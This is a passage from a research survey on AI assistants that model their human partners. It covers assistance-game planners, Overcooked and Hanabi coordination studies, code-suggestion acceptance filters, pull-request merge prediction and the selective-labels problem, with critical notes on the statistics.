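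The piKL builder plans as though the assistant will do nothing. Real people often act with their partner in mind, and an assistant that overlooks this can misread them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which a robot and a person take turns building one of two shapes. At one point, the only good next move for shape 1 is a block at the side, while for shape 2 a block at the side or on top works. The robot assumes that the person builds efficiently and ignores it, so it gives a side block a probability of 1 under shape 1 and 1/2 under shape 2. If it starts with a 25% belief in shape 1, a side block raises that only to 40%, and the robot goes on to complete shape 2. A block on top would also lead it to build shape 2, so a person who wants shape 1 has no move that stops the robot from building the wrong shape.

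Their remedy is for the robot to expect the person to choose moves partly for what they communicate. Someone who wanted shape 2 would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a side block must mean shape 1. They prove that one move is enough to identify the goal in games where every goal has a distinguishing move of this kind. Other researchers have worried that such a robot would do badly with people who don't choose their moves that way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it would still respond more readily to the person's actions. The piKL builder may have picked up some communicative habits from its anchor, since half of the recorded games included a helper, but its search adds none.

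### The assistant with real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues also built an assistant by imitation, much as companies begin training chatbots and coding assistants. They first trained it to predict building actions in 10,000 simulated games, then fine-tuned it on recordings of the human helper. When the piKL builder stood in for the person, this assistant built 2.9% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 241. AssistanceZero built 26% and reduced the builder's actions to 179.

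Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in an order that varied between participants. They did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions to place and break blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that the assistant removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

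This is good evidence that the whole system helps people, at least with this task. The study provides weaker evidence about the partner model, because no participant worked with an AssistanceZero agent trained on a different one. The evidence for piKL's advantage over the other human models comes entirely from simulation.

### Tracking what each partner can do

AssistanceZero has no explicit variable for a person's abilities. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) presents TICC-MCP, a planner for cases where the person and the robot are good at different things. In the paper's task, the two collect items on a shopping list that only the person can see. A robot that assumes its partner is fully capable would tend to conclude that an item the person never picks up is not on the list.

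Each hidden state in the search contains the shopping list, the person's capabilities, and the person's beliefs about the robot's capabilities. The planner represents each capability as a count of successes and failures, so three successes and one failure give a 75% chance of success next time. Each simulation draws one possible hidden state, picks an action for the robot and one for the person, draws success or failure for each, and updates the counts. Lee and colleagues measured trust with a survey and did not include it as a variable in the search. They expected it to grow as the person's beliefs about the robot became more accurate.

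For each possible shopping list, TICC-MCP's search estimates how good every human action would be, then picks the action with the highest total of that estimate and a bonus for rarely tried actions. This avoids having to learn the person's policy from recorded human data, but it assumes that people choose fairly sensibly. The planner also gives the robot extra reward when the person's beliefs about it are accurate, so it can be worthwhile for the robot to use a turn hovering over a bag of sweets to show that it can't pick them up.

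In a study with a real robot, half of the 28 participants worked with TICC-MCP and half with a standard planner that inferred the shopping list but had no model of capabilities. After excluding four people who failed a consistency check, the researchers found that the TICC-MCP group earned significantly more in the last three of five rounds. That group also reported more trust in the robot (p = 0.037), but trust was one of four survey questions, and the difference would not be significant after correcting for four tests. The standard planner also lacked the extra reward for accurate beliefs, so the study can't show whether that reward or the capability model led to these results.

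### Planning on the most likely action

Simulating many possible human actions takes time, so the planner that Carroll and colleagues built for their cooking game uses only the partner model's most likely action and treats it as certain. One layer of the planner searches over tasks such as "get an onion", and a lower layer searches over individual steps. Both use A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path to a goal. Even with the simplified partner predictions, planning was feasible in only two of the five kitchens.

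This planner got stuck when its human model was inaccurate. The researchers had made the simulated partner deterministic too, so with an exact model, the partner always took the action predicted as most likely, and ignoring the others did no harm. When the planner used a clone trained on different games, the pair often fell into loops that lasted for the rest of the run. If the planner predicts that its partner will step aside and the partner stays put, both repeat their actions on the next turn, because each always does the same thing in the same situation. A model that kept some probability on the partner staying put would at least have given the planner a reason to consider another route.

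In the soup example, this shortcut turns any probability above 0.5 into certainty. With a delivery probability of 0.55, the planner values plan A at 10 points and picks it, although it is worth only 5.5. That mistake is small, but it would be serious if a failed plan A lost 50 points instead of scoring zero. With a delivery probability of 0.8, plan A would then be worth 8 − 10 = −2 points, and the planner would still choose it. The planner would also never give up 1 point to watch the person first, because it already treats the outcome as known.

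*VJEPA* (2026), a paper on models that predict how an environment will change, similarly argues that planning on a single prediction often works when there is one main outcome and little uncertainty, but can miss unlikely outcomes with serious consequences. Using the average prediction can be worse. If a driver will turn either left or right, the average path goes straight ahead, which the driver will almost certainly not do. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) points out that the same trained model can lead to different decisions depending on whether the planner uses its average prediction or its full distribution.

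*RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off by comparing several planners for a simulated car that had to overtake another or cross a junction. The planner that considered only the most probable manoeuvre of each other car was the fastest but also the only one to collide, at rates of 2.74% when overtaking and 3.94% at the junction. (Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of runs out of the 30 and 100 performed, so the rates may count something smaller than a run.) A planner that sought a single path safe against every predicted manoeuvre, however unlikely, never managed to overtake. The paper's own planner kept its next 1.2 seconds of driving safe for all the predicted manoeuvres and prepared a separate continuation for each. It had no collisions and overtook in 3.84 seconds on average, compared with 3.71 for the planner that collided.

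An agent can also wait to help until it is confident about the person's goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, compared this approach with planning over all the possible goals. Participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm with a fork towards one of three bites of food. The waiting method gave no help 69% of the time, and the hardest part, turning the fork downwards, came at the beginning. The method that planned over all the goals turned the fork and moved it towards all three bites straight away, since that was useful whichever one the person wanted. People finished faster with this method, used the joystick less and liked it more, but they felt less in control. In an easier grasping task with ten participants, planning over all the goals was again faster, but people leaned towards the waiting method.

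To keep the computation manageable, Javdani and colleagues scored each action for every possible goal, as if the robot would know the goal from the next step on, and averaged the scores weighted by each goal's probability. This method uses the whole distribution over goals but gives the robot no reason to act in order to find out what the person wants.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing solvers for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Its system, REVOIR, looks only one exchange ahead. A language model proposes several weighted guesses about what the user wants, simulates how the user would answer a question under each guess, and estimates how much better the agent's action would be after each answer. The agent asks the question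 only if the expected gain outweighs the burden on the user.

On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it used roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. The users were also played by language models, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made them different from the user model inside the agent.

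Sampling the partner's actions can also miss rare ones. Each AssistanceZero simulation draws one human action for the first step, so 20 simulations have a 36% chance of never drawing a first action whose probability is 5%. If its probability is 1%, the chance of missing it is 82% with 20 simulations and 37% with 100. A coding assistant whose reviewer can only accept or reject a change can avoid this problem at that step by evaluating both outcomes and weighting each by its probability.

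## Does planning with a learned human model help real people?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs human data to work well with people. Some record people playing, build a partner model from the recordings, and use it to train the agent or to plan. Others train the agent with many different artificial partners and no human data, on the theory that an agent that can cope with enough variety will also cope with people. Both groups mostly study zero-shot coordination, in which the agent and the person meet for the first time, without having practised together.

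### Training with a model of people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues made an early case for training agents with human data. For each of five Overcooked kitchens, they collected 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people and split them randomly in half. They used reinforcement learning to train the agent with a clone built from one half, then tested it with a clone built from the other half, which stood in for an unfamiliar person. In four kitchens the agent first had to practise with copies of itself, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let the clone do all the cooking.

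Sixty online participants then each played with one of three agents. One had trained with the clone, one with copies of itself (self-play), and one in a population of three agents that trained together. Across all the kitchens, people scored significantly more with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the population agent (p < 0.01). The clone-trained agent was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. These results exclude 41 games, including many in which people mainly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

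In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually moved in only one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when it carried onions. People learned to work around the self-play agents, which may be why the differences were smaller with real people than in simulation.

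Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one may prepare an agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population agent should have been more robust than the self-play agent but had the same problems. However, the population had only three agents, so it didn't offer much variety.

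### How a best response exploits its partner model

A best response may earn some of its points from errors in its partner model. A clone learns how people respond to the moves that people make, so its response to a move that nobody makes is more or less arbitrary. If that response happens to earn points, reinforcement learning will teach the agent to make the move. A real person will probably respond differently, and may be confused. The pair then ends up in a situation that the recordings don't contain, which a clone would drift into by accident but a best response can learn to seek out.

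The card game Hanabi shows the problem because it depends on hints. In its two-player version, the players build five coloured stacks of cards, each numbered 1 to 5, and earn a point per card, up to 25. They see each other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only by using a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Three failed plays reduce the score to zero. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that trained with each other and came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would have guessed. An agent that learns a best response to a clone can develop similar private signals.

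Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, found signs of this. Their clone of human Hanabi players averaged 19.72 points when it played with itself. An agent trained as a plain best response to the clone averaged 23.19 with it, which they considered suspiciously high for such a weak partner. Expert humans, who should have been better partners than the clone, averaged only 21.21 with the same agent.

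### Staying close to human play

Hu and colleagues proposed piKL3, which applies imitation-anchored search (piKL) in three places. It starts from a model trained to imitate play in about 235,000 games from a board-game website.

1. **A better model of people.** Search anchored to the clone plays 250,000 games, with λ varying between players to imitate different levels of skill. A new network learns to copy those games. Playing with itself, it averages between 21.81 and 22.66 points, depending on the skill setting. The anchor is always the original clone, so the new model keeps human conventions.
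2. **A best response with a penalty.** The agent trains with the new model, but it picks the action with the highest Q(a) + λ × log clone(a) instead of the highest Q(a). With λ at 0.1, a move that people make once in a thousand turns has to be worth about 0.62 points more than a move they make half the time. A small gain from an odd move is therefore no longer enough.
3. **Search during the game.** Before each move, the agent simulates 5,000 continuations, with its partner played by a version of the model from step 1. The anchor is now the agent from step 2, and λ is 2. At that setting, an advantage of half a point multiplies a move's weight by only 1.28, while an advantage of 10 points multiplies it by 148. The search therefore mostly leaves the agent's choices alone but overrules disastrous ones.

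The third step helps in situations the agent never met in training, where its network can recommend a terrible move. Simulating a few turns is often enough to show that the move ends the game. But the search still uses a model to predict the partner's replies, so it is better at catching the agent's own mistakes than errors in that model.

In the first experiment with people, 56 players of varying skill each played one game with a human expert, one with the plain best response and one with piKL3, without knowing which was which. The table gives average scores, grouped by players' self-rated skill. The first row also includes two newcomers.

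| Players | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents scored higher on average than human experts with more than 500 hours of play. But the averages in the first row have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the two agents are statistically indistinguishable, and even their lead over the experts is uncertain. The experts did much better with each other, probably because they shared well-known conventions.

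Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to be most useful with strong players, so they had experts alternate between piKL3 and the plain best response for up to 20 games. The experts averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the best response (p = 0.097). They reached the maximum score in 31.86% of games with piKL3 and 22.52% with the best response (p = 0.058). Neither difference meets the usual 0.05 threshold. It is also unclear which of the three steps helped, because the budget was too small to test them separately. I think this is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for anchoring.

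### Training with varied artificial partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argued that an agent mainly needs diverse training partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 Overcooked agents separately, each from a different random start and playing with copies of itself. It saves three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. The different starts lead to different habits, such as passing a partner on the left or on the right, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled players. The final agent is trained as a best response to all 96 saved partners, which no longer learn, so the agent has to adapt to them.

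Training with unskilled partners was essential. When Strouse and colleagues trained the agent only with the finished versions of its partners, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game with a clone of human players, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Adding partners with different network designs to the full method did not improve the results.

A total of 114 people then played with this agent and with three others: a self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, and an agent trained as a best response to a human clone. People scored significantly higher with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the others, and they preferred it. Training with varied partners may also protect against exploitation, since a trick that exploits one partner's quirk will usually fail with the rest.

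This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches with real people, and training with artificial partners worked better. But the rival human model learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as much data as Carroll and colleagues used, though it gave broadly comparable results. The study doesn't show how Fictitious Co-Play would compare with a best response to a good human model. The AssistanceZero study with real builders doesn't show this either, because it included no agent trained with varied artificial partners.

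Human data may help more in Hanabi than in Overcooked. Hu and colleagues note that most agents trained without human data score around 16 points with a clone of human players, while their own two agents score around 23. They don't consider the comparison fair, since their agents learned from human games. Still, the size of the gap suggests that human data matter more when players depend on shared conventions. In Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen, so a newcomer can often work out what a partner is doing by watching.

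### What artificial variety can miss

Even a large pool of artificial partners can leave out common human behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Partners trained to maximise the score all learn to make onion soup. None of them behaves like a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils that person's soup. Training more partners this way wouldn't help, because they would all pursue the same reward.

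One remedy is to make the training partners differ on purpose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to score badly with one another, which pushes each towards a different way of playing. Its study of Overcooked players found that people follow several conventions. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and its agent was the only one tested that beat this average when playing with people, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained its agents with a range of deliberately imperfect partners and reports good coordination with 40 people. Scores with people were generally lower than with AI partners because participants' experience with the game varied.

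*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang and Liang, 2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens, and trained the agent to predict the next state of the game. The agent did better than the other methods in the comparison, and a partner's skill could be read from its internal representation. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trained a model to generate artificial partners, then adjusted it with a small amount of human play.

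Covering the possibilities becomes harder in larger teams, where an agent also has to fit in with what the people are already doing together. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that nobody can simulate everything people might do, so an agent should also learn to recognise good teamwork and steer towards it. They trained five artificial teams whose agents earned one bonus for acting differently from the other teams and another for actions that made a teammate more likely to do something consequential within the next four steps. A separate network learned to identify which team the last 20 steps of play most resembled. The final agent earned extra reward when play came to resemble a higher-scoring team.

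A study with 30 people compared this agent with two strong agents trained for diversity. Ten people each played alone with an AI teammate, and the other 20 played in pairs with one. Players couldn't talk, and the game waited until everyone had chosen a move. The new agent did significantly better in four of twelve comparisons. With one person, it averaged 251.4 points in a kitchen that required a long chain of steps, compared with 217.0 and 173.7 for the other two agents. With two people, it averaged 479.1 in a kitchen where players had to pass each other ingredients, compared with 435.1 and 423.0. The samples were small, and the pauses removed the time pressure of ordinary play. None of the three agents used human data, so the study only compares methods within the second camp.

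The study also showed a limit of learning without people. In the three-player version of the long-chain kitchen, every learned agent scored below a simple hand-written routine for passing items along, and agents trained with two standard methods scored 68% and 63% below it. If artificial partners can't find a strategy that seems obvious to people, an agent that trains with them won't be prepared for it.

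Another option is to give artificial partners human limitations. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses a game in which two players must land a spacecraft between two flags, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Its 45 artificial partners react after delays drawn from research on human reaction times, typically 140 to 190 milliseconds in total, and need a short recovery period after each action. They also fail to notice small changes in speed and angle, and each partner has slightly different limits.

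In a pilot with 20 people who played alone, these constrained partners behaved more like people than unconstrained agents did. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the constrained partners 1.62 times and the unconstrained agents 6.12 times. On a distance measure combining 22 features, the constrained partners were 4.12 from the human players and the unconstrained agents 7.41, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The constrained partners were still more active than people and varied much less in how long they fired the main engine.

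No one yet knows whether training an agent with such partners helps real people. The agent trained this way did about as well as a Fictitious Co-Play agent when each was paired with artificial partners that neither had trained with. Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 people will play with four types of agent. They will also test whether rankings from artificial partners predict rankings with people, an assumption behind much of the research in this area.

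### Testing the prediction itself

Most of these studies compare whole training methods, so they can't isolate how much an agent gains from predicting its partner. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Zhang and Liang above) came closer. In this study, the language model GPT-4o wrote an Overcooked agent as two sets of if-then rules. The first set predicts what the partner is doing (for example, a partner who has just picked up an onion is probably taking it to a pot), and the second chooses the agent's own action. GPT-4o revised the rules over ten rounds, using results from games with an artificial partner.

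The researchers compared three versions of the agent. In the full version, the action rules use the prediction. For example, if a soup is ready and the agent predicts that the person will deliver it, the agent can start on the next soup instead of going for the same one. In the second version, the language model writes the prediction rules first, but the action rules don't use them during play. The third version has no prediction rules. With 20 volunteers, nearly all new to the game, the full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens, followed by the second version and then the third. The full version's advantage was statistically significant in most comparisons.

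The results with artificial partners were different. Both versions with prediction rules beat the version without them in every kitchen and from both starting positions, but the version that did not use its predictions during play beat the full version in six of those ten settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that artificial partners' actions may be harder to interpret, which would make predictions about them less reliable. The comparison is also imperfect because the three versions are separately written programs and may differ in more than their use of predictions. Still, the test provides good evidence that predicting a partner can help real people, even when the prediction rules come from a language model's general knowledge rather than recordings of players.

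People can also benefit from predictions about the agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a network to forecast an Overcooked agent's next moves and drew them on the player's screen as arrows. Although the agent did not change, teams performed better with the arrows, and people had a better sense of what the agent was about to do.

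### Team score and what people prefer

People don't necessarily prefer AI teammates that achieve higher scores. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people played Hanabi with AI agents and rated them. The team's final score predicted people's preferences only weakly. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with other AI agents, and how often it made plainly good or bad moves. One plainly bad move is discarding a card that the agent knows it could play. An agent could have a good long-term reason for such a move and still look incompetent to its partner.

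The study used eight agents, one of which moved at random, so the correlations come from a narrow range of teammates. It also left out agents that imitate people, including piKL3, because their developers had not released them, so it can't show whether people prefer teammates that learned from human play.

*Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a task where the person and the AI agent had separate scores. Neither score noticeably affected which agent people chose. They preferred agents that kept the two scores close, and they minded a gap less when they were ahead. In Sheng and Paleja's two-person teams, people also trusted their AI teammates less than their human ones.

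## Can an agent predict whether its work will be accepted?

An agent with an acceptance model still has to decide whether to offer its work. AI coding tools make this decision constantly as a programmer types. The tool proposes the next few lines in grey, and the programmer either accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. A good suggestion saves time, but a bad one breaks the programmer's concentration.

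### When to show a suggestion

Let p be the chance of acceptance, B the benefit of an accepted suggestion and C the cost of an interruption that leads to nothing. On average, showing the suggestion is worth p × B − (1 − p) × C, while hiding it is worth zero. The tool should therefore show it when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

Suppose an accepted suggestion saves 30 seconds and a rejected one wastes 10. The tool should then show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance saves 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6 seconds on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 2 seconds. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the model gives 40% to suggestions that programmers accept 20% of the time, the tool will show them and lose an average of 2 seconds on each.

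In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe two ways to build such a threshold into a product. One is a separate filter, which an outside programmer found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. The filter computed a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. The three can only guess that this score was a calibrated chance of acceptance, but if it was, the threshold implies that an accepted suggestion helps nearly six times as much as a rejected one hurts.

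Cursor trained the suggestion model itself to stay silent when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence zero. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before.

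A filter can even block a request before the language model writes anything. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that predicts acceptance from signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, without using the code itself. It blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate for the remaining suggestions rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

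The filter can't account for all of that rise. On held-out data, it blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers later rejected and 3.5% of those they accepted. At those rates, filtering would raise acceptance from the original 18.4% to about 27%, some seven points below the observed rate. Developers may also have grown used to the tool, or fewer interruptions may have made them more receptive. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared two periods without random assignment and only nine developers used the tool regularly.

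### Does the model judge the code or the developer?

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used far more data. The researchers built a model called CSAP from the logs of an AI coding tool at a large technology company, covering 113 developers and 12 projects over six months. The number of interactions is given as 66,329 in the abstract and 66,239 in the method section. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of the interactions and tested it on the rest.

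CSAP's accuracy was 0.973. The reported error rates imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the test suggestions, so a model that always predicted rejection would have scored about 0.90. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the always-reject model would score 0.5, and CSAP scored 0.922. CSAP was a much better predictor than either alternative in the study. The filter the company was already using scored 0.574 on the original test set, and a general language model given the same inputs scored 0.864.

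CSAP has twelve inputs, none of which describes the suggestion itself. Eleven are averages or totals for the developer or the project over the previous seven days, such as the share of suggestions the developer accepted, and the twelfth is the editor's version. If the tool had one correct suggestion and one useless one for the same developer at the same moment, CSAP would give both the same probability of being accepted. Jiang and colleagues did test properties of the suggestion, including its length and its similarity to the code above it, but these differed too little between accepted and rejected suggestions to be useful. The researchers think the most important factor is whether the suggestion matches what the developer means to write, which can't be determined from the logs in advance.

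CSAP's two most important inputs were the editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate. Accuracy fell to 0.899 without the version and to 0.908 without the acceptance rate, both about the same as always predicting rejection. The company would not reveal which language model produced each suggestion, but it confirmed that newer editor versions generally came with newer models. Developers were more likely to accept suggestions in older versions, which the company attributes to its model having become outdated as code libraries changed.

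I'm surprised that a model without access to the code predicts individual decisions to accept or reject a suggestion this well. Acceptances must have been heavily concentrated among certain developers, weeks and editor versions, which could reflect changes in the tool as much as people's habits. Either way, a tool can use CSAP to decide when to withhold suggestions, but not to choose between two of them.

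It is also unclear whether CSAP's probabilities would work in the threshold rule. To stop the model from ignoring the rare acceptances, Jiang and colleagues gave them more weight in training, in inverse proportion to how common they were. If developers accept 10% of suggestions, an acceptance counts nine times as much as a rejection, and the best output for a suggestion with true probability p becomes

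0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

A true chance of 10% then comes out as 50%, and a true chance of 25% as 75%. A designer who wanted the threshold at a true chance of 25% would have to set it at 75%, or first convert the outputs back to true chances.

The reported cross-entropy values seem to contain no information about calibration, although the paper treats CSAP's low cross-entropy as a sign of good calibration. For every method, the value is close to the error rate times 13.8, the penalty for a wrong prediction made with 99.9999% confidence. The values appear to come from yes-or-no predictions instead of the model's own probabilities.

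### Predicting whether a pull request will be merged

A pull request gives a model more information, since it comes with a title, a description and a complete set of changes. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) studied requests from both people and coding agents. Their predictions used only what a maintainer could see when the request arrived, including the length of the text, the size of the change, the popularity of the project and the time of day.

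Their best model had an F1 score of 0.958, but a model that always predicted a merge scored 0.957, because maintainers had merged 91.8% of these requests. F1 combines the share of predicted merges that were right with the share of real merges that the model predicted. The AUC is more informative. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen merged request above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model reached 0.676. With equal numbers of human and agent requests, the best AUC fell to 0.609. The most useful inputs were the lengths of the description and the title, which ranked above most measures of the change itself.

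Superficial signals like these, available at submission, are therefore weak predictors of acceptance. Pansuriya and colleagues found that maintainers rejected some small, clear pull requests after discovering that the code did the wrong thing, and quickly accepted some untidy ones because the change was routine for that project. A model that could read the code and knew the project's usual practices might predict acceptance better.

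Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, report much higher AUCs of 0.878 for 6,618 human requests and 0.960 for 33,596 agent requests. But they aimed to explain past outcomes, so their inputs include the review discussion and who closed the request. The most informative input was whether the same account submitted and closed the request. When it did, the odds of merging were about 219 times as high for human requests and 5,419 times as high for agent requests. Of the merged agent requests, 77.5% were merged by the submitting account, presumably in many cases by the developer who had set the agent to work. An agent can use this input to predict acceptance only if it knows in advance who will decide.

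Each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for pull requests written by humans and 2.8% lower odds for those written by agents. Yoshioka and colleagues suggest that a long discussion of an agent's work often reflects how much needs correcting.

### How much a verdict says about quality

In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), Nachuma and Zibran found that receiving any review was the strongest correlate of merging for agent pull requests. Large changes were less likely to be merged, as were requests whose history the submitter rewrote during the review. Adding tests or making more revisions had no significant association with merging after controlling for other factors. The researchers also read 60 requests closely, half of them unmerged. Of the 30 unmerged requests, ten failed because of a disagreement about design, seven because the work was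 incomplete, and only two because automated checks failed.

Reviewers can fairly reject working code because they disagree with its design, and Peralta and colleagues found many rejections with no recorded technical fault. In their sample, the agent's work was visibly at fault in 47.8% of the rejected requests from OpenAI Codex but 24.2% of those from Devin, whose requests were more often rejected for duplication, inactivity and other workflow reasons. An acceptance model trained on both would predict rejection more often for Devin's requests. That difference would partly reflect the projects where people use Devin, so an agent that treated it as a measure of code quality would be partly wrong.

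Merges can also mislead, because maintainers sometimes accept something better than what the agent first submitted. Peralta and colleagues found this in 15.4% of the merged requests they examined, which had needed either feedback that the agent acted on or corrections that a reviewer made directly. Another 79.1% were merged with no visible exchange of this kind. By contrast, all 30 merged requests in Nachuma and Zibran's close reading involved a productive exchange with a reviewer, but the researchers had picked some of their cases deliberately.

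In a more controlled test, published in March 2026, four active maintainers of the widely used open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes outside their normal workflow. They were not told who had written the changes. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so the researchers also gave them 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this correction, the AI models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests, compared with about 35 points before it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not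 have been merged.

The agents had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after feedback. The researchers therefore don't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The models tested, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have also since been superseded. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. The correction also assumes that the maintainers were as inconsistent in judging AI-written changes as human ones.

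Maintainers accepted only 68% of these human changes in this review, although the project had already accepted all of them once. The conditions were artificial, since the problems were old and the usual automated checks were unavailable. But if ordinary review is anywhere near as inconsistent, an assistant can't justify a 95% forecast of acceptance from the quality of the code alone.

### Work that never gets a verdict

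An acceptance model used as a filter affects its own training data. When the model gives a suggestion a low score, the tool hides the suggestion, so nobody accepts or rejects it and there is no outcome to check the score against. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. Banks have it too, because they never learn whether the people they refused loans to would have repaid.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on the accepted cases can end as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows. In a version of their example adapted to code, 90% of an assistant's changes are tidying-up and 10% are bug fixes, and the reviewer would accept all of them. The assistant's crude model has one adjustable number, which can only treat both kinds equally or favour bug fixes at the expense of tidying-up.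 If the reviewer gives a verdict on every change, the best setting gives both kinds a 50% chance of acceptance.

Now suppose the model starts out rating bug fixes as slightly more likely to be accepted, and the assistant submits only changes with at least a 50% predicted chance of acceptance. It submits bug fixes, the reviewer accepts every one, and retraining pushes the model's preference for bug fixes to its maximum. The model then predicts with high confidence that the reviewer would reject tidying-up, even though tidying-up is 90% of the work and the reviewer would have accepted all of it. The reviewer never changed, and collecting more data of the same kind would not correct the prediction.

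CSAP would be especially prone to this if a company used it as a filter. Because it scores the developer and the setting, a low score would hide every suggestion, good or bad. A developer who rejected many suggestions one week might see hardly any the next, and would then have little chance to accept suggestions that could raise the score.

The simplest remedy is to show some of the hidden work. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends auditing suppressed items at a known rate that doesn't depend on the model's scores. Randomizing only among the items that pass the filter doesn't help, because the hidden ones still have no chance of being seen. An audit can take little time. Al Awad and colleagues' filter blocked 768 requests, and showing 5% of them would have added about 38 suggestions. At 10 seconds per rejection, these would have taken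 the developers a little over six minutes in total.

Such a small audit only detects large errors. In their held-out data, developers had accepted 1.9% of the suggestions the filter would have hidden, so 38 audited suggestions should produce about one acceptance. If the true rate had risen to 20%, the audit would produce seven or eight, which the designers would notice. If it had risen to 5%, the audit would produce about two, which they could easily mistake for chance.

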